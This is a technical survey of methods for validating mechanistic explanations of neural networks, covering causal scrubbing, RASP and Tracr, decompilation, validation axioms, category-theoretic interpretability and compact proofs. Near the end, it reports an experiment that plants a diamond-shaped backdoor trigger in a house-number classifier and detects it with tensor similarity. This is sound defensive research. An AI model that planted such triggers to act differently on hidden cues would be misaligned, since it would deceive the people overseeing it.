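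Redwood Research describes two other ways an explanation can get a misleadingly high score. First, a model may have attention heads that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, those heads only hurt performance, so an explanation that leaves them out looks better than it should. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small, where they make the correct name less likely. Second, two parts of a model may tend to make errors in the same direction. Taking their values from separate inputs lets some of those errors cancel, which can make the scrubbed model more accurate.

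Causal scrubbing also can't properly test some true hypotheses. If a component encodes a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, a fair test would swap inputs with nearly equal values, but causal scrubbing requires exactly equal ones. If only one text in the dataset has a certain property, the method has nothing to swap it with.

Redwood Research replies that a better argument can always overturn an explanation of a model, whatever the test. They suggest letting an adversary add the details that change a hypothesis's score most, which can show that the hypothesis left out something important.

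The authors later became less confident about what a score means. In comments on Redwood Research's post, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote that he had wrongly thought he knew how to interpret the numbers. He would have taken 95% to mean that an explanation was basically correct, but he was unsure what the much lower scores they usually got meant. In a later review, he still considered the metric the most reasonable one available. He thought the project's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability. He also thought few others had adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several toy models, including one for modular arithmetic.

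Shlegeris would rather judge an explanation by whether it helps with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. This would avoid deciding what 72% means, but an explanation could be useful for one task and wrong about everything else.

### Writing explanations that compile

Nodes in an interpretation graph can contain any function, including ones that a transformer couldn't easily compute. RASP, a programming language from 2021, allows only operations that correspond to parts of a transformer. Its two main kinds of variable are *s-ops*, which hold a value for each token, and *selectors*, which correspond to attention patterns. In outline, a RASP program that finds the words occurring exactly once would be:

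```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = number of positions that same selects for each token
once  = (count == 1)
```

This resembles the proposed algorithm for the indirect object task. Writing it this way also exposes a difficulty with the first "John", which would have a count of 1 because a position in GPT-2 can't see later ones. The model can't tell that the name is repeated until it reaches the second "John".

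Tracr, released in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Because the network's algorithm is known in advance, unlike GPT-2's, researchers can apply an interpretability method to the weights and compare the result with the program.

A method that works on a compiled model may still fail on a trained one. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, models compiled with Tracr use only hard attention, which selects positions outright instead of spreading weight over them, and they often have more layers than they need. To get more realistic test cases, the paper converts compiled models into ones whose weights have the same distribution as trained weights.

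Rousell, in *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation*, argues that RASP and Tracr put ease of writing ahead of realism. His language, TLang, describes transformers at a lower level, in terms of features (directions in the residual stream), attention heads and neurons. In outline, this neuron signals that a name should come next if the current token and the previous one are both names:

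```
reads:     previous_is_name + current_is_name
threshold: 1
writes to: name_comes_next
```

Each feature is 1 for a name and 0 otherwise, and the neuron's threshold is 1. Two names add up to 2, which exceeds the threshold by 1, so the neuron writes 1. A single name only reaches the threshold, so it writes 0. To compile the program, TLang assigns each feature a direction, then turns the neuron's input into a row of one weight matrix, its output into a column of the next, and its threshold into a negative bias.

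Compiling forces the author to settle details that a verbal account can leave out. Rousell's program for the indirect object task has three heads. One marks repeated tokens, the next notes which tokens are marked, and the last copies a name that isn't among them. The first head finds repeats by attending to tokens identical to the current one, but every token is identical to itself. Rousell therefore makes the head attend equally to a marker at the start of the text. Every position it attends to contributes +3, and the marker contributes another −6:

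$$\text{new token: } 3 - \tfrac{6}{2} = 0, \qquad \text{second occurrence: } 3 - \tfrac{6}{3} = 1 .$$

On the sentence about Mary and John, the compiled model gives "Mary" a logit of 1 and "John" a logit of 0. It also marks the final "to" as a repeat, since "to" appears twice. This is harmless because the last head only copies names.

Errors are also easier to find in a program than in prose. Rousell's induction program, as printed, never connects its prediction to the output logits, and TLang leaves them unconnected by default. Running the printed version would reveal this immediately. The version behind his figure does produce logits, so it must have included the missing setting.

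A working program shows only that a transformer could solve the task this way. Rousell calls his circuits idealised. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, while Rousell's version has three. TLang also differs from GPT-2 in using ReLU neurons and rotary position embeddings, which encode how far apart tokens are. Rousell illustrates each circuit with a single run and does not measure accuracy over many prompts.

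### Recovering programs from trained models

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) go in the opposite direction, from weights to a program, in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first translate a small GPT-2-style transformer into D-RASP, a version of RASP that uses the same softmax attention as the transformer. The translation is exact if the rescaling steps can be replaced by linear ones. But it needs a variable for every path through the network, just as path patching needed four copies of $x$, so the program grows exponentially with depth. A second stage removes whatever has little effect on the output and replaces the learned matrices with simple operations where possible.

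For finding the most frequent character in a string, the translation of a one-layer model had 56 lines and that of a four-layer model had 16,201,616. Both shrank to the same kind of three-line program, which counts the characters and predicts the one with the highest count. For a model that copies strings without repeated characters, the recovered program was roughly:

```
a1     = for each position, the token before it
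a2     = the token at the position where a1 matches the current token
output = a2
```

This is the induction circuit, which the method found without anyone proposing it.

Huang and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the program made the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs, with every scored position in an input having to match. They trained models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150:

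| | Handled longer strings | Recovered | Didn't handle longer strings | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The pattern fits an existing conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models they couldn't decompile probably contain no such program. This may be true of the models that failed on longer strings. But the method also failed on five languages where the model did generalise, so failing to decompile a model is weak evidence that it contains no simple program. Huang and colleagues don't expect an entire language model to reduce to a short program, though parts of it might.

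*Weights to Code* (2026) makes recovery easier by extracting Python from a "Discrete Transformer" built for the purpose. This avoids having to interpret ordinary activations, but it doesn't explain existing models.

For existing language models, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, settle for approximate programs. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of a head's attention pattern and asked for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. To score a function, they compared its pattern $\hat A$ with the real pattern $A$:

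$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})} .$$

If a token gives two earlier tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the function predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150. The best program for each head, chosen from the whole collection, scored an average of 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one Claude had written for a different head.

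They then ran the models with programs in place of real attention patterns. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. But they replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of these mostly attend to the first token and do little else. In TinyLlama, deleting heads was no worse than replacing them with programs until about a quarter were gone. In GPT-2 and Llama, programs did better than deletion throughout. On question-answering tests, however, programs and deletion gave nearly the same results in GPT-2 until about half the heads had been replaced or deleted. High performance after a replacement is therefore poor evidence for a program unless deleting the same head would have lowered performance.

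The programs explain only part of what an attention head does. They predict which tokens it attends to, while the original weights still determine what it copies from them. Because each program takes the text directly as input, it also replaces the computation in all the earlier layers that determined where the head attends.

### Four axioms

All these tests judge the explanation by the output, so they can miss errors in the intermediate steps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) also requires an explanation to match the network's internal states. The idea comes from *abstract interpretation*, a technique from the 1970s for analysing programs without tracking exact values. For example, a tool can work out that −3 × 5 is negative from the signs alone. The tool needs an *abstraction* function $\alpha$, which turns −3 into "negative", and a *concretisation*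 function $\gamma$, which maps "negative" back to numbers.

For a neural network, $\alpha$ turns activations into symbols that people can understand, and $\gamma$ turns symbols into activations. The researcher divides the network $t$ into parts and the explanation into the same number of steps, $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ Let $T_i(x)$ be the network's activation after $i$ parts, $H_i(x)$ the explanation's result after $i$ steps, and $R_i$ the rest of the network. Slightly simplified, the axioms are:

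| Axiom | In plain words | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | the first $i$ steps give the state that the network is in | $\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(x)$ |
| 2. Component equivalence | step $i$ is right if it starts from the network's actual state | $\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))$ |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | the first $i$ steps can replace the first $i$ parts without changing the output | $t(x) = R_i(\gamma_i(H_i(x)))$ |
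| 4. Component replaceability | step $i$ can replace part $i$ alone without changing the output | $t(x) = R_i(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))))$ |

Each condition must hold for every $i$, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ on random inputs. Axioms 1 and 3 are needed because errors can build up across steps. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every step is right 95% of the time, but the whole explanation could be wrong on every input. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing usually compare outputs, as in axioms 3 and 4, and don't check the internal states directly.

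Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that they had trained on 2-SAT. The task is to decide whether true-or-false values exist that satisfy a formula such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)". Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right on 99.76% of them. Their explanation has three steps:

1. The first layer turns the tokens into a list of clauses.
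2. In the second layer, 34 neurons check whether particular combinations of values satisfy the formula. With five variables there are only 32 combinations.
3. The output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

They described the neurons in two ways. In the simple version, a neuron is active if the formula is true for at least one combination on that neuron's list. In the detailed version, each neuron follows a decision tree, which can also include combinations that reduce its activity. The table gives upper limits on the failure rate, at 95% confidence:

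| Step | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 2, simple version | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2, detailed version | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 3, after the simple version | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 3, after the detailed version | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The simple version does better than the detailed one when only the output is tested, but it describes the neurons less accurately. It gets the state of at least one neuron wrong on almost a third of formulas, far more often than the detailed version does.

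The figures also depend on how the researcher defines $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The 0.004% failure rate for step 1 treats "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" as the same clause, which is reasonable because they mean the same thing. If the order has to match, the rate is 84.9%. In step 2, $\alpha$ counts a neuron as active above 0.5, but $\gamma$ sets active neurons to 2. Without this boost, replacing the first two parts of the network changes the output on 13.5% of formulas in the simple version and 24.9% in the detailed one. The explanation therefore depends partly on how strongly neurons fire, which its true-or-false values leave out.

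Two further axioms would require an explanation to compile into a network. The strict one would require the compiled network to be identical to the original, including its weights, while the weaker one would require only the same architecture and number of parameters. Palumbo and colleagues leave both for future work and mention Tracr as a step in that direction.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation of a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, which says that the model represents numbers as sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. These intermediate values are continuous, so the researcher must decide when two of them count as equal. When they treated values from the second step as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation, they found no failures. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the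 second step failed axioms 1 and 2 on essentially every input.

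## What does category theory add?

The four axioms in the previous section treat a network as a chain of parts. But networks also branch, and many parts work in parallel, like the attention heads in a layer. Category theory, a field of mathematics about how processes combine, can describe any such arrangement. Several groups have used it to define what counts as an explanation of a network and which of two explanations is better.

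### Boxes, wires and functors

A *string diagram* consists of boxes and wires. A box is a process, and a wire carries a value of one type into or out of a box. This is the sum in two steps from the section on causal abstraction:

```
a ---+
     +--[ add ]-- S --+
b ---+                +--[ add ]-- O
c --------------------+
```

*Sequential composition* is the ordinary kind from the first section, in which one box feeds the next. *Parallel composition* places boxes side by side. If $g \circ f$ means $f$ followed by $g$ (the opposite of the order in the second section), $\otimes$ means "side by side", and $\mathrm{id}$ is a plain wire, the diagram is

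$$\mathrm{add} \circ (\mathrm{add} \otimes \mathrm{id}).$$

Only the connections in a diagram matter, so moving a box or bending a wire doesn't change the diagram. A *monoidal category* is a collection of types and processes that compose in sequence and in parallel.

The diagram leaves open what `add` does. A *functor* settles this by assigning a set of values to every wire and a function to every box, while preserving the wiring:

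$$F(g\circ f)=F(g)\circ F(f),\qquad F(f\otimes g)=F(f)\otimes F(g).$$

One functor could assign whole numbers to the wires and ordinary addition to the boxes. Another could use only the values "even" and "odd", with the rule that equal values give "even" and different values give "odd". In the terms of the first section, the diagram is the syntax and the functor supplies the semantics.

Taking a number's parity translates the first functor into the second. One can add 3 and 4 and see that 7 is odd, or work out that odd plus even is odd. The two methods always agree, and because they agree for a single `add` box, they agree for every diagram built from such boxes. A translation with this property is a *natural transformation*. Sorting numbers into "below 10" and "10 or above" lacks this property. The numbers 4, 5, 6 and 7 are all below 10, but 4 + 5 is below 10 and 6 + 7 isn't, so no rule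 for adding the labels could get both sums right.

### Which models count as interpretable?

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz et al., 2024) defines a *compositional model* as a diagram together with a functor that implements it. For a neural network, the functor gives each wire a dimension and each box a learned function. Decision trees, linear models, transformers and causal models all fit this definition, so having a diagram is not enough to make a model interpretable.

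A model's diagram also needs an *interpretation*. The abstract part of an interpretation gives meanings to pieces of the diagram, for example by labelling a wire "brightness". The concrete part gives meanings to values, such as "dark" for 0 and "bright" for 1. Tull and colleagues call a model *compositionally interpretable* if it has a rich structure whose parts come with such meanings. Linear and rule-based models, which are usually considered interpretable, qualify. So do causal models with named variables, conceptual space models, which place concepts in a space with meaningful axes, and DisCoCirc models, which build the meaning of a text from its grammar. A transformer doesn't qualify, because its heads and neurons don't come with meanings, but it would qualify with the same diagram if someone labelled them all correctly.

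A labelled diagram supports some arguments that input-output tests can't. If no path leads from an input to an output, that input can't affect that output. Replacing a box generalises a causal intervention. If the boxes obey known equations, rewriting the diagram can show why an output must be what it is. For instance, `add` gives the same result with its inputs in either order, so swapping $a$ and $b$ can't change $O$. Tull and colleagues leave open how to train models that have such structure.

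### Abstraction, box by box

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull show that $\tau$, causal abstraction's translation from network states to algorithm states, is a natural transformation. A *query* is a question about a model, such as what it outputs when someone fixes one of its variables. For every high-level query $Q_H$ and its low-level counterpart $Q_L$, the condition is

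$$\tau \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau .$$

One example is a petition with 99 voters. The high-level model records only how many people vote yes in each of three groups of 33, and whether the petition passes, which takes more than 49 votes. If someone fixes the first group at 20 yes votes while the others contribute 18 and 15, the petition passes in the high-level model. In the low-level model, 573,166,440 combinations of individual votes put the first group at 20. Each gives a total of 53, which also translates to "passes".

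Several published definitions are this equation with different queries. For example, constructive abstraction lets a researcher set variables to any value, while a weaker version allows only values that arise when the model runs, as interchange interventions do.

Their new definition, *component-level* abstraction, matches each box of the algorithm with a piece of the network's diagram and requires the equation to hold for each box. If it does, agreement on questions involving several boxes follows from how the boxes are wired together. For example, Network A from the section on causal abstraction computes $h_1 = a+b$ and $h_2 = c$ and outputs their sum. If the inputs are digits, there are a million ways to choose a base and a source for swapping $S$, but checking the boxes takes only 100 pairs of digits for the first addition and 190 pairs of $S$ and $c$ for the second.

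Not every constructive abstraction can be split up like this. An abstraction of a deterministic network can be if and only if every path from one variable's neurons to another's passes through the neurons of a variable that the second directly depends on. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all interesting abstractions meet this condition. Transformers may often violate it, because the residual stream gives each head a direct route to every later layer. If the variables are heads and the algorithm is a chain of steps, the first step can bypass the second.

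The theory also covers variables spread over many neurons by first applying an invertible change of coordinates. It places few limits on that change, so the non-linear representation dilemma remains.

### Two explanations that must agree

Causal abstraction needs an algorithm to test. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, instead look for a good way to divide up a network before anyone has a hypothesis. Their starting point is again a diagram $D$ with a functor $F$ that gives the boxes their learned functions. They then require two kinds of explanation. $I_S$ explains a part from the structure of the diagram, while $I_C$ explains it from its behaviour. The two must agree:

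$$I_S = I_C \circ F .$$

Someone explaining a model from its structure alone could label a head "copies names" without checking that it does. Studying only behaviour could show what the whole model does, but not how. The equation also means that two boxes with the same function must get the same explanation, so any difference in their roles has to be explained by the wiring.

Calling every box "a mathematical function" would satisfy the equation. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add *compositional faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to be detailed enough to rebuild each box. If $I_C^*$ is the rebuilding step and $d$ measures the difference between two functions, every box $f$ must satisfy

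$$d\big(F(f),\, I_C^*(I_S(f))\big) \le \epsilon .$$

The researcher chooses the tolerance $\epsilon$ and $d$, which could compare the functions on ordinary text or under interventions. The Python programs that Hayes and colleagues wrote for attention heads are explanations of this kind, since each produces an attention pattern to compare with the head's real one.

According to Gauderis and colleagues, rebuilding every box also recovers the behaviour of the whole model. This is true when $\epsilon$ is zero, but otherwise errors can grow from box to box. For example, if ten boxes in a row each double their input, and each rebuilt box adds an extra 0.01 to its output, the final result is off by 10.23.

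### The cost of a description

Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest explanation, measured in bits, that is faithful enough. This preference comes from the *minimum description length* principle, which usually balances a model's length against its fit to noisy data. Because a network's weights are known exactly, the researchers can fix the tolerance for error first and then minimise the length.

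Nobody can directly measure how long an explanation is for a human reader. Gauderis and colleagues put an upper limit on it by adding two costs:

$$L(I_S(D)) \;\le\; \underbrace{L(D) + \sum_f L(F(f))}_{\text{representation cost}} \;+\; \underbrace{L(I_C)}_{\text{interpretation cost}} .$$

The representation cost covers the wiring and the contents of each box. The interpretation cost covers translating those contents into human concepts, so it depends on the reader.

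A *refinement* replaces boxes with diagrams of simpler ones without changing the model's overall function, or while changing it by no more than a set tolerance. It is *compressive* if the representation cost doesn't rise. The *parsimony criterion* states when a compressive refinement from $M$ to $M'$ gives a total at least as short:

$$L^{\mathrm{rep}}(M) - L^{\mathrm{rep}}(M') \;\ge\; L^{\mathrm{int}}(M') - L^{\mathrm{int}}(M) .$$

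The representation term must decrease by at least as much as any increase in the interpretation term. This follows from the definition of the total, so the hard part is measuring the two changes.

The worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 features, in groups of 8, 24 and 32, and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

| Decomposition | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total |
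|---|---|---|---|
| One 4 × 64 matrix | 256 × 8 = 2,048 | 3 × 16 = 48 | 2,096 bits |
| Box $f$ turns the first 32 features into 4 numbers. The animal box reads these, and the colour box reads them along with the last 32 features | 208 × 8 = 1,664 | 10 × 16 = 160 | 1,824 bits |
| The same, but the colour box reads only the last 32 features | 200 × 8 = 1,600 | 9 × 16 = 144 | 1,744 bits |

The last step removes eight weights and a wire, which leaves the function unchanged only if those weights had no effect. The diagram now has no path from the first 32 features to the colours, so readers can see that they don't influence each other.

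Gauderis and colleagues chose the code lengths by hand and say that the direction of the change matters more than the exact numbers. For the last step, the direction doesn't depend on their choice, because the step only removes things. The comparison with the single matrix can depend on it. If each box or wire took 80 bits, the final diagram would need 2,320 bits, more than the single matrix's 2,288.

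Even the final diagram can be shortened. Since every box is linear, $f$ and the animal box combine into one 2 × 32 matrix. The classifier then needs 128 weights and seven boxes and wires, which comes to 1,136 bits under the same code. This version gives identical outputs but no longer includes $f$ as a separate step. If the network computes $f$ as an intermediate step, the shorter description leaves out part of the mechanism.

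### Five levels of refinement

Gauderis and colleagues also sort existing methods by how closely the new diagram has to follow the original network:

| Level | Example | What has to match | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Post-hoc | saliency maps, which mark the inputs that most affect an output | nothing, as there is no diagram | different mechanisms behind the same function |
| 1. Architectural | attention heads | the diagram is the architecture itself | functions that span several components or occupy part of one |
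| 2. Piecewise | transcoders, which replace an MLP with a sparser imitation | each component, within $\epsilon$ | patterns spread across several components |
| 3. Global | attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another across layers | only the model as a whole, within $\epsilon$ | which original component does what, unless a further assumption connects them |
| 4. Intrinsic | weight-sparse transformers, which have most of their weights at zero from training | nothing, as researchers study the sparse model itself | how any existing model works |

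The patch on head 9.9 belongs to level 1. But other heads can make up for the loss of the Name Movers, so copying the name seems to be the function of a larger group of heads. A level 3 method could represent that group as one part, but that part would be harder to trace back to particular heads.

### Is a shorter description easier to understand?

Compression only helps people if short descriptions are also easy to understand. Gauderis and colleagues turn to a conjecture called the *weak principle of explanatory optimism*, which holds roughly that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system that has implicitly learned explanations of its own. A researcher can build this belief into the encoding by giving shorter codes to structures that seem easier to read, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that if the encoding ranks models in order of how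 hard they are for humans to understand, every compressive refinement satisfies the parsimony criterion.

The proof is short because the condition already assumes most of the conclusion, namely that whatever has a shorter code is at least as easy to interpret. Whether any practical code meets the condition has to be tested, and the paper reports no experiment on a trained network. Even in the classifier example, the code isn't of the required kind, and Gauderis and colleagues simply judge that removing the wire doesn't make the model harder to interpret.

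They answer that none of the formal results assume the conjecture. If it is false for some model, they argue, compression with such a code will also fail, and the failure will show that the model has no simpler interpretation. But compression can also fail because the search was poor, and nobody can know that a code follows what humans find difficult without testing it on humans.

If $I_C$ stays the same, as the criterion assumes, an exact refinement can't change the explanation of the whole model, because $I_C$ depends only on behaviour, which the refinement preserves. The refinement lowers only the upper limit on that explanation's length. The benefit is that the smaller parts can now have their own explanations.

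Splitting boxes adds wires, so a diagram could also grow too large to follow. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that any function a computer can compute efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of steps, each with few inputs. Such a function therefore has a reasonably compact diagram. However, the theorem doesn't show how to find it, and a trained network may compute the function differently.

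### Networks whose weights decompose

Gauderis and colleagues suggest automating refinement with tensor networks, which are string diagrams whose boxes are arrays of numbers. This use is still new, and the 2026 survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* finds tensor methods less developed for interpretability than for any other stage it covers except tokenisation.

Ordinary networks are hard to decompose because of functions like ReLU. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both inputs are 1, but 0 when either is missing, so the output isn't a sum of separate contributions. An informal tutorial from CompInterp, a project by some of the same researchers, recommends multiplication instead. Squaring a weighted sum gives

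$$(x_1 + 2x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + 4x_2^2 .$$

For the input (3, 1), the result is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. Each term depends on only one pair of inputs, so no other input can set it to zero.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) builds whole networks this way and calls them *χ-nets* (chi-nets). Each layer multiplies $Ax$ by $Bx$ entry by entry, where $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices and $x$ includes a constant 1. A network with $L$ layers is therefore a polynomial of degree up to $2^L$. The polynomial's coefficients would fill an enormous array, but the diagram represents this array as a combination of small pieces, so an algorithm can analyse it without writing it out.

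Their algorithm, ODT, works on the weights alone:

1. Going from input to output, it makes each layer orthogonal, which removes stretching and overlap, and passes what is left over to the next layer.
2. At each wire, it ranks the directions by their importance to the whole network.
3. It removes the least important directions.

A three-layer χ-net reached about 85% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, and ODT removed around 70% of its dimensions without reducing accuracy. By one measure, the input to the last layer had about 100 effective dimensions when the researchers decomposed each layer separately, but 13 with ODT, which treats the layers together. The first layers were almost linear, so the researchers could trace each digit back to an image that resembles it.

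At every depth, the χ-nets' accuracy was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below that of a ReLU network, although the abstract describes it as equal to that of ordinary networks. ODT's error guarantee applies to the array of coefficients, not to the accuracy of predictions. Doubling a network's width multiplies the computation by 16. CompInterp reports that transformers with similar changes generally match ordinary ones up to the size of GPT-2, but that the new designs do worse when training data are scarce.

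*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of network to compare models. Its *tensor similarity* is the cosine similarity between two networks' coefficient arrays, after averaging each over the input orderings that don't affect the function. It equals 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. The version in the paper also equals the networks' average agreement on random Gaussian inputs, but a formula gives the value without sampling.

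They tested it on a backdoor. During training, they labelled any house number with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. The trick worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. They then measured how sharply each kind of similarity separated the saved versions of the network from before and after the attack:

| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
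| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but only for someone who already knows the trigger. Tensor similarity detects the change without that knowledge and shows which digit it affects. However, it needs a version of the model from before the attack, and it wouldn't work on most leading models because their layers aren't polynomials. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also ran it on a small language model, a two-layer transformer with attention but no MLPs, where it showed clearer stages of training than the other measures.

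*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins et al., 2026) applies part of the idea to existing language models, including Qwen 3.5. Its autoencoder's features are quadratic functions of an activation, so a researcher can add or compare features through their coefficients, without running the model. Grouping simple features into composite ones reduced the reconstruction error. One composite feature responds to years, and another to words related to the United States. But the features can't distinguish an activation from its negative. The method also decomposes only the activations. Qwen's layers still contain non-polynomial functions, so the coefficients can't show how features in one layer produce those in the next.

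## Which claims about a network's internals can be proved?

Most of the evidence so far comes from running a model on some inputs, and the next input could always be an exception. A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Claims about a network come in three strengths:

| Strength | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on samples | GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 on 100,000 indirect object prompts | all other prompts |
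| Proved for a bounded region | a circuit matches the whole network on an image, even if every pixel changes slightly | all inputs outside the region |
| Proved for all inputs | a network finds the largest of four numbers at least 95% of the time | which inputs it gets wrong |

It is easy to prove what a network outputs for a single input because, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, the step-by-step record of the run is a formal proof. If there are few enough possible inputs, one can prove a claim about all of them by running the network on each. Such a proof doesn't explain anything, though, and its length grows with the number of inputs.

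### How a verifier bounds an output

A *verifier* is a program that receives a network, a set of inputs and a forbidden outcome, and tries to prove that no input in the set leads to that outcome. The small network from the section on queries shows how this works:

$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

Suppose we want to prove that $F$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ is between 0 and 2. The crudest method bounds each term separately. The first ReLU is between 0 and 2, the second is between 0 and 1, and the third is 0. $F$ must therefore be between −2 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because the method allows $x$ to be 2 in the first term and 0 in the second.

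A better method keeps track of how each term depends on $x$. In this range, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is just $x$. The second ReLU bends at 1, so the verifier encloses it between two parallel lines:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) = \frac{x-1}{2} + e, \qquad 0 \le e \le \tfrac12 .$$

Now $x$ cancels out:

$$F(x) = x - 2\left(\frac{x-1}{2} + e\right) = 1 - 2e ,$$

which is between 0 and 1. This proves the claim for infinitely many inputs without listing the regions where $F$ is linear.

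Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do the same in many dimensions. Their verifier describes a set of activations as a centre plus a list of directions, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. Multiplying by a weight matrix transforms this description exactly. Each nonlinear function adds an error like $e$, so the bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

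A *sound* verifier never proves a false claim, but it may fail to prove a true one. Splitting the inputs into smaller regions gives tighter bounds but takes longer. Getting an exact answer for a ReLU network is NP-hard.

### How an explanation shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations of a network's internals to prove claims about all inputs with less computation than checking every input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

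Each proof has two parts. The first is an argument that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is the record of running that program on one network's weights. The second part is much longer, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

According to their explanation of the networks, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

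The first shortcut needs only a small part of this explanation. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so in the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, a mixture of 10 and 20 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. The program therefore only has to check simpler sequences that keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other, such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. This means going through triples of numbers instead of all sequences of four. The proved accuracy is lower because a sequence only counts as correct if all its simpler versions are.

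Even shorter proofs go through pairs of numbers and rely on the full explanation. Numbers far below the largest get so little attention that the program can assume the worst case for what the head copies from them.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check triples | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Check pairs | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

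The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second and loses another 25 percentage points.

The averaging trick shows how knowing a network's structure can improve a bound. Suppose one part of a network adds $-10y$ to the right answer's lead and another adds $10y + z$, where $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1. The total is $z$, so it's never below 0. If the program takes the worst case of each part separately, it gets −10, because it uses $y=1$ in the first part and $y=0$ in the second. The trick moves the second part's average over $z$, $10y + 0.5$, into the first part. The worst cases are then 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct 0. The trick only helps if someone has noticed that the second part depends mostly on $y$.

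### Noise

No explanation covers everything in a network. An ordinary ablation sets the unexplained parts to neutral or typical values, but a proof has to assume that they take the most damaging values possible. Gross and colleagues call this a *pessimal ablation*.

This means that small errors can greatly weaken a proof. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it shows why they cancel. Gross and colleagues simplified the three matrices behind the attention scores one at a time. Each simplification introduced a small error, and the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy they could prove was too low to be useful. When they multiplied the matrices first and then simplified the product, the error stayed small.

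They suspect there's often no short explanation for why errors cancel in a neural network. If so, better interpretability wouldn't solve the problem, and researchers would have to settle for weaker guarantees about typical behaviour.

### Explanations that don't give a proof

Compact proofs establish how well a network performs, and only indirectly support the explanations they are based on. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses them to grade explanations that come from other methods. A good explanation should give a tight bound on performance with little computation.

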